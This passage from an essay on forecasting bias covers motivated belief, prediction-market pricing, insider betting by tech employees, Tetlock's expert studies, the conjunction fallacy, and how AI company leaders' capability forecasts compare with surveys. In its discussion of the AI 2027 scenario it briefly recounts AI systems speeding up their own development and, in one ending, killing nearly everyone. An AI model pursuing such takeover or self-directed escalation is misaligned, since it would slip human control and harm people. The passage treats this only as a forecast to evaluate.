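Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, did not find the same effect in 26 years of Japanese growth forecasts from 53 institutions. Banks, brokers, insurers and trading companies all benefit from a strong economy, while research institutes are fairly indifferent. Yet the research institutes were more optimistic, and the banks were more pessimistic than average about the following year. The American growth forecasts in the section on reputation did not lean toward the employer's interest either.

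The two results are compatible if the bias depends on how directly the outcome affects the forecaster. An exporter's margin on every sale depends on the yen, while national growth affects a bank only indirectly. But Ito's data cover only two years, during which the yen mostly rose, and Ashiya's cover four business cycles, so the wishful pattern may also be less general than it looked.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

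*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) separated cause from effect by studying stakes assigned at random. At competitive debating tournaments, the organisers assign each team to argue for or against a motion and give it 15 minutes to prepare. The study surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, just before and just after they spoke. One question was whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll had seen more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. A "yes" would have helped the side arguing against free movement.

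The researchers rewarded honest answers by making each debater's chance of winning a cash prize equal to one minus the Brier score.

Before they were assigned sides, the two groups gave the same answers. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points on facts that favoured one side, and by 6 points on how likely teams on their side were to win in other rooms, which had nothing to do with their own skill. After an hour of hearing the opposing case, the gap on facts was still about 5 points, and most of that remained the next day.

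Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the gap on facts, which was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. This fits motivated belief better than deliberate shading, which a larger prize should have reduced. The gap on facts was 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among more experienced ones, but the two groups were equally overconfident about their side's chances.

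Arguing a side reduced accuracy modestly. Debaters had an average Brier score of about 0.345, against 0.307 for judges who answered the same questions without arguing a side. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, so the questions were hard and the facts obscure. People may be harder to sway on subjects they know well.

Schwardmann and colleagues found part of the explanation in how debaters prepared. The debaters thought of more arguments for their own side, then failed to allow for having looked mainly for those. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also got higher marks, which suggests that people argue more persuasively when they believe their case.

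The effect is about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. In one of those studies, which comes closer to a financial stake, Chen and Gesche (2017) gave some advisers a commission for recommending a particular investment, and those advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. The study had only 99 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it appeared in what the advisers bought as well as in what they said. A company spokesperson argues one side for years instead of 15 minutes, and nobody has measured whether the effect builds up over that time.

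### How mortgage managers bought their own homes

After the American housing crash of 2007–09, many people assumed that bankers had known prices would collapse and had kept selling mortgage investments anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at the houses of managers in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages and selling investors claims on the payments. The managers' own houses are useful evidence of what they believed, because a house is usually a large part of a family's wealth and people don't buy one to please an employer.

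"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 midlevel managers in securitization, taken from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. It compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and location. If the managers had known about the bubble, they should have sold homes in 2004–06 or at least avoided buying more.

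The managers did neither. In 2005 they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners in their group, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They also sold fewer homes that year than either group. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York, although the Californian comparison involved only 52 people. From 2000 to 2010 the managers' housing investments did significantly worse than those of either group.

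Bonuses could also explain the purchases. The average income of managers buying homes rose by 37% between the pre-boom years and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. But managers who expected a crash should have treated those bonuses as temporary and bought modest homes for their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of that, though their income data were noisy. The managers also sold many of their boom-time homes soon afterwards, which suggests that they had overestimated how long the money would last.

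The study doesn't cover chief executives or beliefs about the riskiest borrowers, and the managers might have hedged in ways that property records do not show. It also can't show why they were unaware. Their jobs may have shaped their beliefs, or people who doubted the housing market may have left the industry before 2006 and so never appeared on the conference list. It is still good evidence against the claim that these managers privately foresaw the crash. But a reader who relied on their views because they were sincere would have been wrong about house prices.

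Researchers could study AI staff in the same way, by comparing their mortgages and pension savings with those of engineers at other companies. Employees' decisions about their own company's shares are less informative. Cheng and colleagues note that loyalty influences these decisions, and many employees of private companies can sell only when the company allows it.

### Why a position can improve a forecast

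Traders also lose money when they are wrong, whereas most of the forecasters in earlier sections face no penalty for error. Suppose two groups start with equal money. One correctly believes that each of a series of events has a 50% chance, and the other believes the chance is 70%. If each group bets the share of its wealth that it believes will maximize its long-run growth, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is 60% at first. After 20 events, of which ten happen, the accurate group holds 85% of the money and the price has fallen to 53%, without anyone having to identify the biased group or change its mind.

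Opposite biases can also cancel. If exporters with $1 million think there is a 40% chance that the yen will rise, and importers with $1 million think there is a 60% chance, the price is 50% even though both are biased. Betting markets beat the statistical models in the 2024 US election, which suggests that the biases of partisan bettors can cancel in this way.

The mechanism works only if there is money on both sides and the contracts settle often enough for wealth to move from the worse forecasters to the better ones. A single question about AI in 2036 can't meet the second condition until it is too late for the forecast to be useful.

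### When opposing traders do not cancel out

In a thin market, one trader can set the price. Suppose an automated dealer uses the logarithmic rule from the first section, at a scale of $1,000 per unit. A company that believes an event has a 50% chance can push the price from 50% to 80% by risking $916. It gains $470 if the event happens, so its expected loss is about $223. That is a small price for a headline reporting that its product has an 80% chance of success, according to a market. In a busy market, other traders would profit by pushing the price back.

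A share's price can reflect only the optimists' views if sceptics cannot bet against it. Suppose half of investors think a share is worth $140 and half think it is worth $60. If both can trade freely, the price will be near $100. If the sceptics can only stay away, and the optimists have enough money to hold all the shares, the price will be $140. To bet against a share, a sceptic has to borrow it, sell it and buy it back later, which costs money and risks heavy losses if the price rises first. Cheng and colleagues point out that betting against house prices was harder still, because attempts to create a market for it had failed to attract traders. Prediction markets avoid this problem, since anyone can buy the "no" side of a contract, but it remains serious for shares in private AI companies, which outsiders can rarely borrow.

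Inside information makes prices more accurate when insiders trade, but it can keep out outsiders who have useful evidence. Suppose a dealer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will launch a product this month, and trades a contract that pays $1 if it does. One trader in five is an employee who knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the launch is coming, 60% of orders will be to buy, and otherwise 40%. A purchase should raise the dealer's estimate to 60%, and a sale should lower it to 40%. To avoid losing money, the dealer has to sell the contract for at least 60 cents and buy it for at most 40. An outsider with good evidence that the chance is 55% can't trade at a profit, so the price doesn't reflect that evidence.

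### Why a ten-year contract misstates the probability

Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 60% chance that an AI system will pass some test within ten years. A "yes" contract pays $1 in ten years if it does, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it does not. Savers can earn 4% a year elsewhere, so a dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰, or about 68 cents, today. The most a buyer should pay for "yes" is

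0.60 × 0.676 = 0.405.

Someone who reads the 41-cent price as a probability will underestimate the probability by 19 percentage points. If buyers want a return of 8% a year because the bet is risky, the price falls to 28 cents.

The "no" side has the same problem. It is worth 0.40 × 0.676, or 27 cents. An exchange has to collect $1 for each new pair of contracts to cover the $1 it will pay out, but two buyers who agree on the probability will together pay only 68 cents. A new pair will be opened only if the buyer of "yes" puts the probability at least 48 points higher than the buyer of "no" does. The next table shows the range of "yes" prices at which neither side gains by buying.

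| Probability everyone believes | Most a "yes" buyer will pay | Price above which "no" buyers gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 cents | 36 cents |
| 60% | 41 cents | 73 cents |
| 95% | 64 cents | 97 cents |

The top row shows that prices can also be too high. If enthusiasts push the price of a 5% event to 20 cents, a sceptic would have to lock up 80 cents for ten years to collect an expected 95 cents, a return of 1.7% a year. The money would earn more in the bank, so the price stays too high. Prices of long contracts can therefore understate the probability of likely events and overstate that of unlikely ones.

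Exchanges can fix much of this by paying interest on the money they hold. At 4%, the "yes" contract in the example would be worth 60 cents again. Without interest, a reader must know what return traders require to correct the price. A price of 41 cents implies a probability of 60% if they want 4% a year, but 88% if they want 8%.

Asking forecasters directly avoids the problem, and the forecasters can include AI systems, which now compete with the best humans. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) paid $8 for one company's system to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, compared with 8.8% from a rival's system and 5–10% from a human superforecaster. These estimates may share the same mistakes, but they are probabilities, while a market price can differ from the probability traders believe. If traders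 all believed 7% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the price of a contract on the same question could be anywhere between 4 and 46 cents without giving anyone a reason to trade.

### AI launches and bets by company staff

The AI contracts that have attracted suspected insiders settle quickly and concern decisions made inside companies. OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to an internal message from its head of applications, had used confidential company information in outside prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, adds that the company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The same reporting identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including some on the release dates of the video generator Sora and the language model GPT-5, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading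 Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 newly created accounts bet more than $309,000, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026).

New accounts and good timing do not prove that employees placed the bets. A leak could have reached outsiders, and one person could have controlled several accounts.

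In the best-documented case, federal prosecutors in New York charged a Google software engineer with fraud in May 2026 over bets on Polymarket. The bets were about which people would top Google's search trends for the year, not about AI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the engineer looked up confidential company data, risked about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026), citing the complaint, reports that the engineer first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer D4vd when internal data showed D4vd leading. These are allegations, and the engineer's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

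If the allegations are true, this engineer had a strong incentive to be accurate, and changed the forecast when the evidence changed, which someone promoting a favourite would have been slower to do. But such cases are weak evidence of how well AI insiders predict capabilities years ahead, because an employee who knows a launch date doesn't have to forecast it. The bets can also create a new distortion, because an employee who has bet on a launch date and works on the product has a reason to hurry or delay it.

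Traders with better forecasting methods can profit too. Alexander met a founder whose AI system had, by the founder's account, turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi. At fair prices, any strategy would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. A single trader is unlikely to be that lucky, but one among many thousands of small accounts could be, and a journalist would hear about that one. The founder also sells forecasts. Alexander believed this founder and another who reported large profits. If their accounts are accurate, market prices have been leaving out a good deal of public information, and AI traders are now adding it.

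### Reading AI expectations from interest rates

A market on human extinction could never pay its winners, and a contract on an economic transformation might pay them in dollars they no longer need. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates instead. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. Both groups will lend only at a higher rate, so an expectation of either outcome should raise long-term rates today. In the standard model,

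real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth in consumption,

where the real rate is the rate after inflation and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, γ = 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 20%, it would be 21%. If investors were sure that such growth would begin in 20 years, the average rate on a 30-year bond would already be about 9%.

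Chow and colleagues concluded from long-term real rates in the US, then between 1% and 2%, that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity within the next few decades. Anyone who disagreed could bet against long-term bonds and profit before any transformation happened, because rates would rise and the bonds would fall in value as soon as other investors came to agree. For example, a move from 3% to 9% would cut the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end by more than 80%.

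This last point only partly answers the lock-up problem. The bet pays off when other investors change their minds, which may take years, and someone who has borrowed bonds to sell them can run out of money first. A person who expects extinction must also spend the profits beforehand to benefit, and few people want to rearrange their lives to do that.

A more basic objection is that the formula uses the growth in consumption that savers expect for themselves, rather than growth in the whole economy. Workers who think AI will make the economy rich but take their jobs may expect to consume less later, and so would save more now. People may also save to own shares in whatever AI companies produce. Either response would push interest rates down while expectations of AI were rising. Rates also respond to government borrowing, central banks and inflation risk, and companies' borrowing for data centres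 can raise them even if no lender expects AI to transform the economy.

Finally, interest rates reflect only what investors think. Stock analysts' estimates of technology companies' capital spending were far too low for both 2024 and 2025, so investors who relied on them misjudged even a single year of the AI boom. Low rates in 2023 were good evidence that few large investors were betting on an imminent transformation, but much weaker evidence that none was imminent.

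## Holding to a story: fame, detailed scenarios and slow updating

Some forecasters have a stake in an explanation rather than an outcome. A commentator known for one theory of how technology develops sells books, talks and advice because of that theory. Buyers want a clear explanation and may take a change of mind as a sign that the expert never understood the subject.

Under the first section's formula, with the reward for sounding sure set at b = 0.4, someone who believes 60% does best by saying 80%, and someone who believes 40% does best by saying 20%.

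A forecaster who loses authority by changing their mind has an incentive to ignore small pieces of news and respond only partly to large ones. Suppose a forecaster said 80% last year, the evidence now supports 50%, and the authority lost with each 10-point change is equivalent to adding 0.02 to the Brier penalty. The best report is then 60%, because the loss of authority from moving the last 10 points would outweigh the reduction in expected error. If the evidence supports anything between 70% and 90%, the best report is still 80%.

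### Tetlock's experts

The best-known evidence on expert commentary comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project. At a 1984 meeting on American–Soviet relations, he heard renowned experts make authoritative predictions that contradicted one another, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). He then collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

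The 284 participants came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counted more than 82,000 predictions by 2003, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) counted 28,000 forecasts. The two figures probably describe the same data, because the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question.

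In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives examples of the questions. One was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among each question's possible outcomes.

Someone who knows nothing can give each outcome a third of the points and score 0.67 every time on Brier's original scale, which sums over the three outcomes. An expert who puts all ten points on one outcome scores 0 if it happens and 2 if it doesn't, so they must be right two times in three to match the person who knows nothing. Overconfidence can therefore cancel the benefit of knowledge.

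The specialists were barely more accurate than random guessing, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but lost to simple statistical rules, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Their accuracy hardly depended on years of experience, a doctorate, access to classified information or whether the question fell within their own field.

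The experts' style of thinking did affect their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many little things and accept that they conflict. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, and CXO Advisory's summary of the book describes the best forecasters as moderate foxes who tolerate counterarguments and hedge their predictions.

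Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* reports that the experts whom the media courted most were the least accurate. Fame may make experts bolder, or the media may seek out experts who are already bold, since CXO Advisory notes that the media prefer decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes. The same doubt applies to the economists who depend on publicity.

Paying customers have done little to correct this. The economist Robin Hanson observed in *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the patrons who fund prominent hedgehogs show little interest in funding forecasting contests large enough to attract them. He suspects that most people who pay to be associated with prestigious academics care little about their accuracy. If so, hedgehogs can keep claiming to forecast well with little risk of being tested.

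The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. A list of three sensible outcomes does help an ignorant guesser a good deal, and a study that leaves out what every specialist knows will make specialists look ignorant. This objection weakens the comparison with chance, but it matters much less for the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, since both groups faced the same kind of question.

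### Explaining away a miss

Tetlock also tested whether experts changed their minds when events went against them. The benchmark was Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory. The expert says that a government has an 80% chance of falling within five years if the theory is right, and a 30% chance if a rival theory is right. The government survives. The expert's confidence in the theory should then drop to

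(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 40%.

Most people dislike cutting their confidence in their life's work from 70% to 40%, and the experts had several ways to avoid it. They could say that the forecast was wrong only about timing and the government would fall soon, or that the government had nearly fallen, perhaps during a riot in the third year. They could also blame bad luck, such as a jump in oil prices that rescued the budget. SoBrief's *Expert Political Judgment* lists a further defence, that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, and notes that experts blamed bad luck for their failures far more often than they credited good luck for their successes.

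Experts judged historical near misses by a similar double standard. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history might have gone differently. They tended to reject the idea that events could have turned out otherwise when it threatened their preferred account of the past, and to accept it when it helped defend a failed forecast. Both tendencies were strongest among people who scored high on the need for simplicity and firm answers.

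Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, since riots sometimes nearly topple governments. But experts used them much more for misses than for hits, which reveals the bias. A forecaster who says beforehand how late an event could be before it counts against the theory will find it much harder to excuse a miss this way.

### Why added detail persuades

A story with a clear chain of causes is easier to believe than a bare claim. But two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one alone, so each added detail lowers a story's probability or leaves it the same. Judging the combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

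Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested professionals on this at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations in 1983. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

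No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. The second group may have learned from the question that Poland could cause a rupture. If so, the first group had failed to think of an obvious way the event it was estimating could happen, and a reader who compares a bare forecast with a detailed one will make the same mistake.

The fallacy also appeared when people could compare the options and had money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can come up only if the shorter sequence does too. The chance to win real money did not help, because the students did not see their mistake. Of the 125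 who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, about the same as the 62% who chose it when the bet was hypothetical.

Rewording the question helped more. When asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. That share fell to 25% when students were asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, and to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

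Suppose a battery start-up tells investors that its cell will work at full size, a carmaker will sign a contract, a factory will open on time, costs will fall as planned, and drivers will buy the cars. If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happen, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The whole plan sounds more likely than that because each step sounds likely.

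The multiplication is correct only if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps have happened, or if the steps are independent. If each step was estimated on its own, the chance of the whole story could be anywhere from 0%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 80%, if one underlying cause decides all five.

A low probability for the story also doesn't mean a low probability for its ending. If the start-up has another 15% chance of succeeding some other way, perhaps by selling batteries to power companies, its total chance is 48%. Someone who believes the whole story will overestimate the chance of success, and someone who dismisses success because the story is unlikely will underestimate it.

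People who sell stories therefore gain by adding details. *Burdensome Details*, an essay that discusses the Istanbul result, suggests that futurists may be producing very detailed accounts of the future that are far less probable than they seem.

### AI 2027 and its date

The most widely discussed recent technology scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, AI systems take over the coding at a leading American company in early 2027 and then speed up their own development until, by the end of the year, they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, and in the one its writers thought more likely, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

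The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many readers mistook it for the median, the date by which the team thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 17%, 2029 13% and all later years together 50%, with no single later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive later, and the median is the end of 2029. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and that of Eli Lifland, another member of the team, was 2031.

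The effort of rewriting also helped keep the scenario's date at 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by the time it was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept the scenario centred on 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying". Lifland gave a fuller version of this explanation in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where moving the story by a year or two was described as a lot of work. The team disclosed this, but it shows how a detailed story can keep a forecast from being updated even when nobody wants to mislead.

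According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers repeated the confusion when the forecasts changed. They compared the scenario's most likely year with the team's new medians, or with the output of a new model at median settings. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Measuring from 2027, the year in the scenario's title, overstates Kokotajlo's delay by one year and Lifland's by four.

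The team has also graded its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the story took about 18 months in reality. In the scenario, the best score on a test of fixing software bugs reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Averaging over the 15 predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, but they preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 concerned computing power.

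By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of the story's events had not happened. The Chinese government had not, as far as the team could tell, merged its companies' AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure against hackers than in the story. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

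In November 2026 the team moved its forecasts sharply earlier. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, such a speedup by November had a chance of less than 4% even under the settings of Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress. The whole team now expects AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

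This record looks different from that of Tetlock's hedgehogs. The team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, and published the changes. Its figure of "65% of the pace" expresses the off-on-timing defence as a number that others can check. But the figure only measures speed along the predicted path, so an event that never happens, such as the Chinese merger, barely affects it. The November change also rested mainly on one report, whose estimate of the total speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. The team argues for a pause in frontier AI development, which gives it a reason to stress urgency, but it published later dates in 2025 even though they weakened its case.

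### The person who called it

Audiences often judge forecasters by one spectacular success. An earlier section showed that when everyone holds the same belief, correctly predicting a rare event is almost no evidence of skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that it can even be evidence of poor judgment. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, they reason that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, and so are more likely to be right when something extreme happens.

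Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and 20 overreact to every hint. In a year when a boom is coming, 5% of the careful forecasters and 40% of the overreactors predict it. In a normal year, 1% of the careful forecasters and 30% of the overreactors predict a boom. After a boom, four careful forecasters and eight overreactors can say they predicted it, so two-thirds of the successful forecasters are overreactors. But if booms come one year in 20, an overreactor's prediction of a boom is right only about 7% of the time, compared with about 21% for a careful forecaster's.

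Denrell and Fang found the pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasts of interest rates and inflation. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell 2013) reports that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose contrarian predictions had come true once or twice seemed the wisest, but were wrong more often than not.

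Daily Speculations, an investor's blog, objects that the newspaper data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. That is a serious limit, because a short period contains few extreme events. The argument also depends on extreme events being rare. If large changes come year after year, as they did in technology companies' capital spending, the bold forecasters may be reading the evidence correctly, and the consensus will look accurate only in the quiet years before the changes begin.

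The remedy is to count all of a person's predictions. The AI 2027 website lists four correct predictions from a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They include limits on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The site also says that the scenario got many things wrong. Four correct predictions chosen afterwards are weak evidence of skill. The later grading of AI 2027 is better evidence because it includes the misses.

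### What a story adds to a number

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. They also noted that a useful statement has to be informative as well as likely. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one of between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

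A causal story also helps people see which events should change a forecast. Someone who knows the battery start-up's five steps, and not just its 33% chance, can raise the estimate to 51% when the cell works and the carmaker signs, and can rule out this route to success if the factory never opens. A story is most useful for revising forecasts when its author attaches a probability to each step. Lifland gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to one detail of AI 2027, the exact goals that the AI systems develop.

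Writing out a whole scenario can reveal problems that separate probabilities hide. Lifland said that the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which the world slows down long enough to make AI safe, but couldn't make the politics realistic. Harford similarly says that scenario planning is valuable partly because it gets experts and decision makers to think together in a structured way.

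But a scenario that lists only the most likely event at each point can also mislead. Lifland gave the example of a bizarre event with a 3% chance each month. Such a scenario would leave it out every month, yet it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from the publication of AI 2027 to the end of 2027. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such events, although each one would have given critics something easy to attack.

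Concrete claims are also easier to correct. Outside critics found errors in the model behind AI 2027's dates, and in July 2025 Lifland pushed his median back two years, partly because of the corrections. The team hoped readers would respond with their own scenarios and offered prizes for the best. Few good ones appeared, to Lifland's disappointment, so most readers saw one detailed path to 2027 and no equally detailed alternative.

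## How AI insiders' forecasts of capabilities have scored

The leaders of AI companies have forecast AI capabilities too early, but independent forecasters have mostly missed by more, forecasting them too late. If the pressures described so far ruined forecasts, the leaders' forecasts should be among the worst on record, because they face most of those pressures at once. They own large stakes, they need investors and customers, and journalists quote them most when they are bold.

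### What insiders gain from fast forecasts

The money at stake is easiest to see at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put its value at $965 billion in June. A forecast that raised the share price by 1% would therefore add almost $10 billion to the value of shareholders' stakes. Some shareholders could soon cash in such a gain, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers shares that existing holders are selling as well as new ones. The seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so other shareholders could not outvote them over a failed forecast.

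Forecasts of rapid progress can also help a company raise money and attract researchers, who may prefer to work where they expect breakthroughs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Few investors would finance those purchases if they expected AI progress to stall.

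Forecasts can also influence law. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan, that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as apparently the only AI company with an official date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar forecast that month at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), where he also called limits on chip exports to China essential. The case for those limits is stronger if such systems arrive soon.

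AI companies also have reason to play down their forecasts, because talk of mass unemployment or catastrophe can bring regulation and frighten investors. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing plays down the danger and tries to make the company sound normal. Naming a year is also risky, and a leader who wanted only to create excitement could do so with a vague promise that nobody can prove wrong.

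The leaders probably believe much of what they say. Anthropic's computing commitments are about 12 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and a company that privately expected slow progress would be reckless to promise that much, even with investors' money. Amodei's optimism also predates Anthropic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's future co-founders were among the first to conclude, while working at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, that more computing power and data would keep making AI better at all kinds of tasks. People who doubted this were unlikely to found an AI company, which may explain company leaders' optimism better than deliberate overstatement does.

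### What staff and outside experts say in surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, can help reveal whether insiders shade their forecasts, because they gain nothing from giving it a bold number. It includes 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, some of them technical staff at leading AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported medians for each group and quoted participants without naming them, so nobody could become famous for a bold answer.

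Comparing each pair of the four groups on 68 forecasts gives 408 comparisons. The groups differed significantly in only 32 of them (7.8%), and chance would produce about 20 such differences even if the groups agreed exactly. Industry professionals did not systematically expect faster progress than academics did. However, each group is small, so the test could have missed a moderate difference, and the industry group was not limited to people at the leading AI companies.

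*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the organisations that build the most advanced models with academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Participants estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario. Forecasts differed much less between the five groups than within them. The median AI company employee, like the median member of every other group, expected substantial advances by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

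The leaders' public statements are much bolder. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Amodei expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a more cautious range of five to ten years in August 2025. The average panel expert gave a 23% chance to a world in 2030 in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cancer cures on its own, and a 28% chance to one in which AI has improved little.

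Murphy and colleagues accept that these public claims do not match the panel's questions exactly. Still, there is a wide gap between leaders and everyone else, including industry employees. Leaders may exaggerate in public. They may also be unusually optimistic people, or the employees who answer surveys may be more cautious than their colleagues. The surveys can't show which explanation is correct or whose forecasts were right. If the leaders were exaggerating and the panel was accurate, the panel's forecasts should have been closer to what happened.

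### Forecasts that have come due

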